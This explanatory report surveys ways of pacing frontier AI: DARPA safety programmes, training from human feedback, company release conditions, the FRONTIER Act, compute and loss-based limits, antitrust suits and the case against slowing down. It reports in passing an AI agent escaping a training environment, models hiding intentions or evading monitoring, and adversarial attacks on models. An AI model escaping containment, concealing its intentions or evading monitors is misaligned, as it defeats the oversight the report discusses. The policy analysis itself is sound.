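| XAI (Explainable AI) | 2017 | Systems that give users reasons for their answers |
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) | About 2020 | Defences against inputs designed to fool a model |
| AIQ (AI Quantified) | About 2025 | Mathematics that predicts what an AI system can and cannot do |
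| SABER (Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness) | 2025 | A red team that attacks military AI as an enemy would |

DARPA spreads each programme over many contracts, so total spending is hard to determine. Eleven teams built systems for its Explainable AI programme (XAI) over four years. Oregon State University received $6.5 million and the company Charles River Analytics close to $8 million. If the other teams received similar amounts, XAI cost $70–90 million, or about $20 million a year. That annual cost is roughly 1% of the $2.2 billion the Pentagon requested for AI research in fiscal 2027.

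XAI's managers reported mixed results in 2021. Users preferred systems that explained themselves, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them could interfere with the task. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, which is when an officer checking a list of targets needs help. The finding is therefore useful for military work, even though XAI did not make modern language models explainable.

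GARD worked on defences against deceptive inputs, which had a poor record. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences and broke six completely and one partly. GARD's teams built free software for testing such defences in a standard way. On a common test with small images, the best published defence correctly classified about 66% of attacked images in 2020 and 74% in 2024. Researchers outside GARD did part of the work behind that improvement, and 74% is still too low for a weapon.

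AIQ and SABER are too new to judge. SABER could supply the deliberate attacks that Courtney found missing from formal military testing. Its methods will help only if the reduced testing offices have the staff to use them.

### Whether safety research speeds up capability

Some critics object that safety research often makes models more useful, which brings in money and shortens the time left for safety work. Their best example is training from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed in 2017 to teach AI goals that nobody can write as a formula.

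People compare two outputs and choose the better one. A separate "reward model" learns to give each output a score, r, that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce high-scoring outputs. In the 2017 study, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

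OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November. The investment that followed probably contributed to the sixfold growth in AI chip sales in 2023.

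Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, replied to the critics in 2023. He thought companies would soon have built useful chatbots anyway, for example by training models to imitate good answers, and that harder alignment research needed the 2017 method as a foundation. He may be right about both, but the method made models easier to sell at the time. The objection also applies to how researchers measure progress. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a company can report better safety when it has only built a stronger model.

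The objection that safety research also makes models more capable is much weaker for work that customers don't pay for. Stopping a model from escaping a test environment, or checking whether it hides its intentions, does little to make it better at programming. Companies already have a commercial reason to fund safety work that improves their products, so foundations and governments get more from their money by funding the rest.

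### Conditions that companies set for themselves

A release condition is something a developer must show before it sells a model. Today companies mostly set these conditions in their own safety frameworks, so the company that would lose money from a delay decides whether to delay. This arrangement worked when OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra, but release conditions do not apply to models that staff use internally.

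Anthropic has also begun to delay earlier steps. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models.

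The 14-day wait will have a small effect. If Anthropic finished such a model every nine weeks, researchers would be without the newest one 22% of the time, but they could still use the previous model. If the new one made research 10% faster, the wait would reduce the pace by only about 2%. Amodei presents it as a small first step.

In September Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, the evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them.

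METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the uses and limits of such access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and described the kind of evidence that was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation.

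### The FRONTIER Act

A law could impose the same duties on every developer. The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. Its main requirements, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), are public descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits, assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents. Larger developers would have more duties.

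*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill grew out of a more ambitious one, the 269-page Great American AI Act, published on 4 June. That act would have required twice-yearly audits of the biggest developers, but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

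An audit is weaker than a licence. An auditor can reveal that a company ignored its own rules, but the company can still release the model unless someone has the power to stop it. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a separate House bill would let officials shut down or restrict risky models.

Any such law would also need an agency with enough technical staff. CAISI is the obvious candidate. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would make it permanent in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law requiring tests would also need to set a minimum period for them, because testers often get only days with each model.

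Progress has been slow. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but that none had reached the full House. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

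The other dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national rules to avoid a "patchwork" of state ones. This would save companies some effort, but a weak national law could replace stronger state laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would also require outside evaluators and limit how far AI can improve itself. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum in most areas and let states go further.

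### Limits on compute

Computing power looks like a good thing to limit, because training needs large data centres full of chips that officials can count. A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of text

Keep the Future Human, an essay in favour of limiting the computation used to train AI models, gives 10^27 operations as an example of a ceiling. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations, or 9% of that ceiling. The US government would ask companies to stop larger runs if the companies were based in the United States, did business there or used chips made there.

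A fixed ceiling on training compute gets weaker as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained under the ceiling two years later can match one that would have needed nine times the compute when the ceiling was set. Even if developers' compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow threefold a year instead of 7.5-fold, doubling in about seven and a half months rather than four. Progress would probably slow somewhat more than that, because researchers need compute to find better methods.

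Training compute has also become a poorer measure of a model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also train models on text from other models and use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and the rules often don't cover this work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining could become less effective as companies turned to such methods.

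A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 supports that warning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would have used less than a tenth of the operations allowed under the example ceiling. They would also have been below the 10^26 threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law, although the law still covers a developer that has trained even one model above it.

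Limits on single training runs also leave most research unrestricted, since final runs use only about a tenth to a quarter of research compute at the companies with published estimates. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose instead to limit all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities. Companies could use the rest for safety research and serving customers.

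Under such a rule, someone would have to decide which experiments count as capability research. Companies would have a reason to relabel capability work as safety work, and the two can be hard to separate, as training from human feedback shows. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research through. Inspectors would need detailed records of what each company's chips were doing, and only the companies and their cloud suppliers have those records now.

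### The argument over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different approach on 22 November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his plan for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

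Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose two models have to predict the next three words of a sentence, and give the correct words these probabilities:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 4 |
| Model B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2 |

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the cube root of the product, or of the *n*th root for *n* words. Model A's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words, and Model B's to a choice between two. Lower perplexity is better. The loss in scaling laws is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures rank models the same way on the same text.

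OpenAI published scores for its own models that fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. These scores must be on some scale other than perplexity, such as loss, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1, which a model reaches only if it is always certain and correct.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more able, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

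Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They argued that careful companies needed shared rules to avoid falling behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

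Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most serious is that loss misses what models learn after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

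| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would react. At almost no cost, a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

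His figures are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" too, so the two scientists disagree less than headlines suggest. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's abilities and of whether it can evade monitoring, along with a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR tried to measure this speedup in its report on Anthropic, but remained very uncertain even with unusual access.

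Each company also measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights, and can't tell which company a shared limit would stop first. To set such a limit, the companies would first have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of their training data.

### Lawsuits for and against slowing down

Agreements between competitors carry legal risk in the United States. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

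The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself, and executives who praise one another's essays have not necessarily agreed to anything. A signed pact on shared limits would be easier to challenge, and a safety motive might not save it. In 1978 the court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

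The companies can reduce their antitrust risk by each adopting limits independently or by asking Congress for a law, since antitrust law generally does not forbid competitors from lobbying together. The US Chamber of Commerce found in November that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to get than a law, but it would not stop private customers from suing.

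A second suit seeks the opposite, a block on further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

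An injunction would legally bind the companies, unlike a voluntary promise. But the nonprofits must first show they have suffered a loss that lets them sue, and a judge may hesitate to halt an industry under a general consumer law. Even a complete victory would leave Chinese developers and other American companies free to continue.

### The case against slowing down

If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 3 million more deaths. A disaster that killed all 8 billion people would cause about 2,700 times as many deaths, so on this crude count the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by about 0.04 percentage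 points.

A delay might not help, because it is useful only if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangers that matter, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a complete halt because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states could take the lead.

A slowdown could also help the least careful developers. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the companies that kept to a limit fell behind those that didn't, the average model in use could become less safe.

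Progress may also jump when a limit ends. If developers trained no new frontier models for a year but chips and methods kept improving at their recent rates, their next one could have about 7.5 times the effective compute of the last. Testers would have no intermediate models to learn from. Raising the limit in steps, as OpenAI suggests, would avoid most of this problem.

Verification is the hardest problem to solve. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in an earlier statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. Milder limits need less surveillance, but someone still has to inspect each developer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that an industry racing for customers and investors should police itself, and points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown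 while it was winning. A limit would be easier to trust if inspectors answered to a government and could publish their findings without the company's permission.
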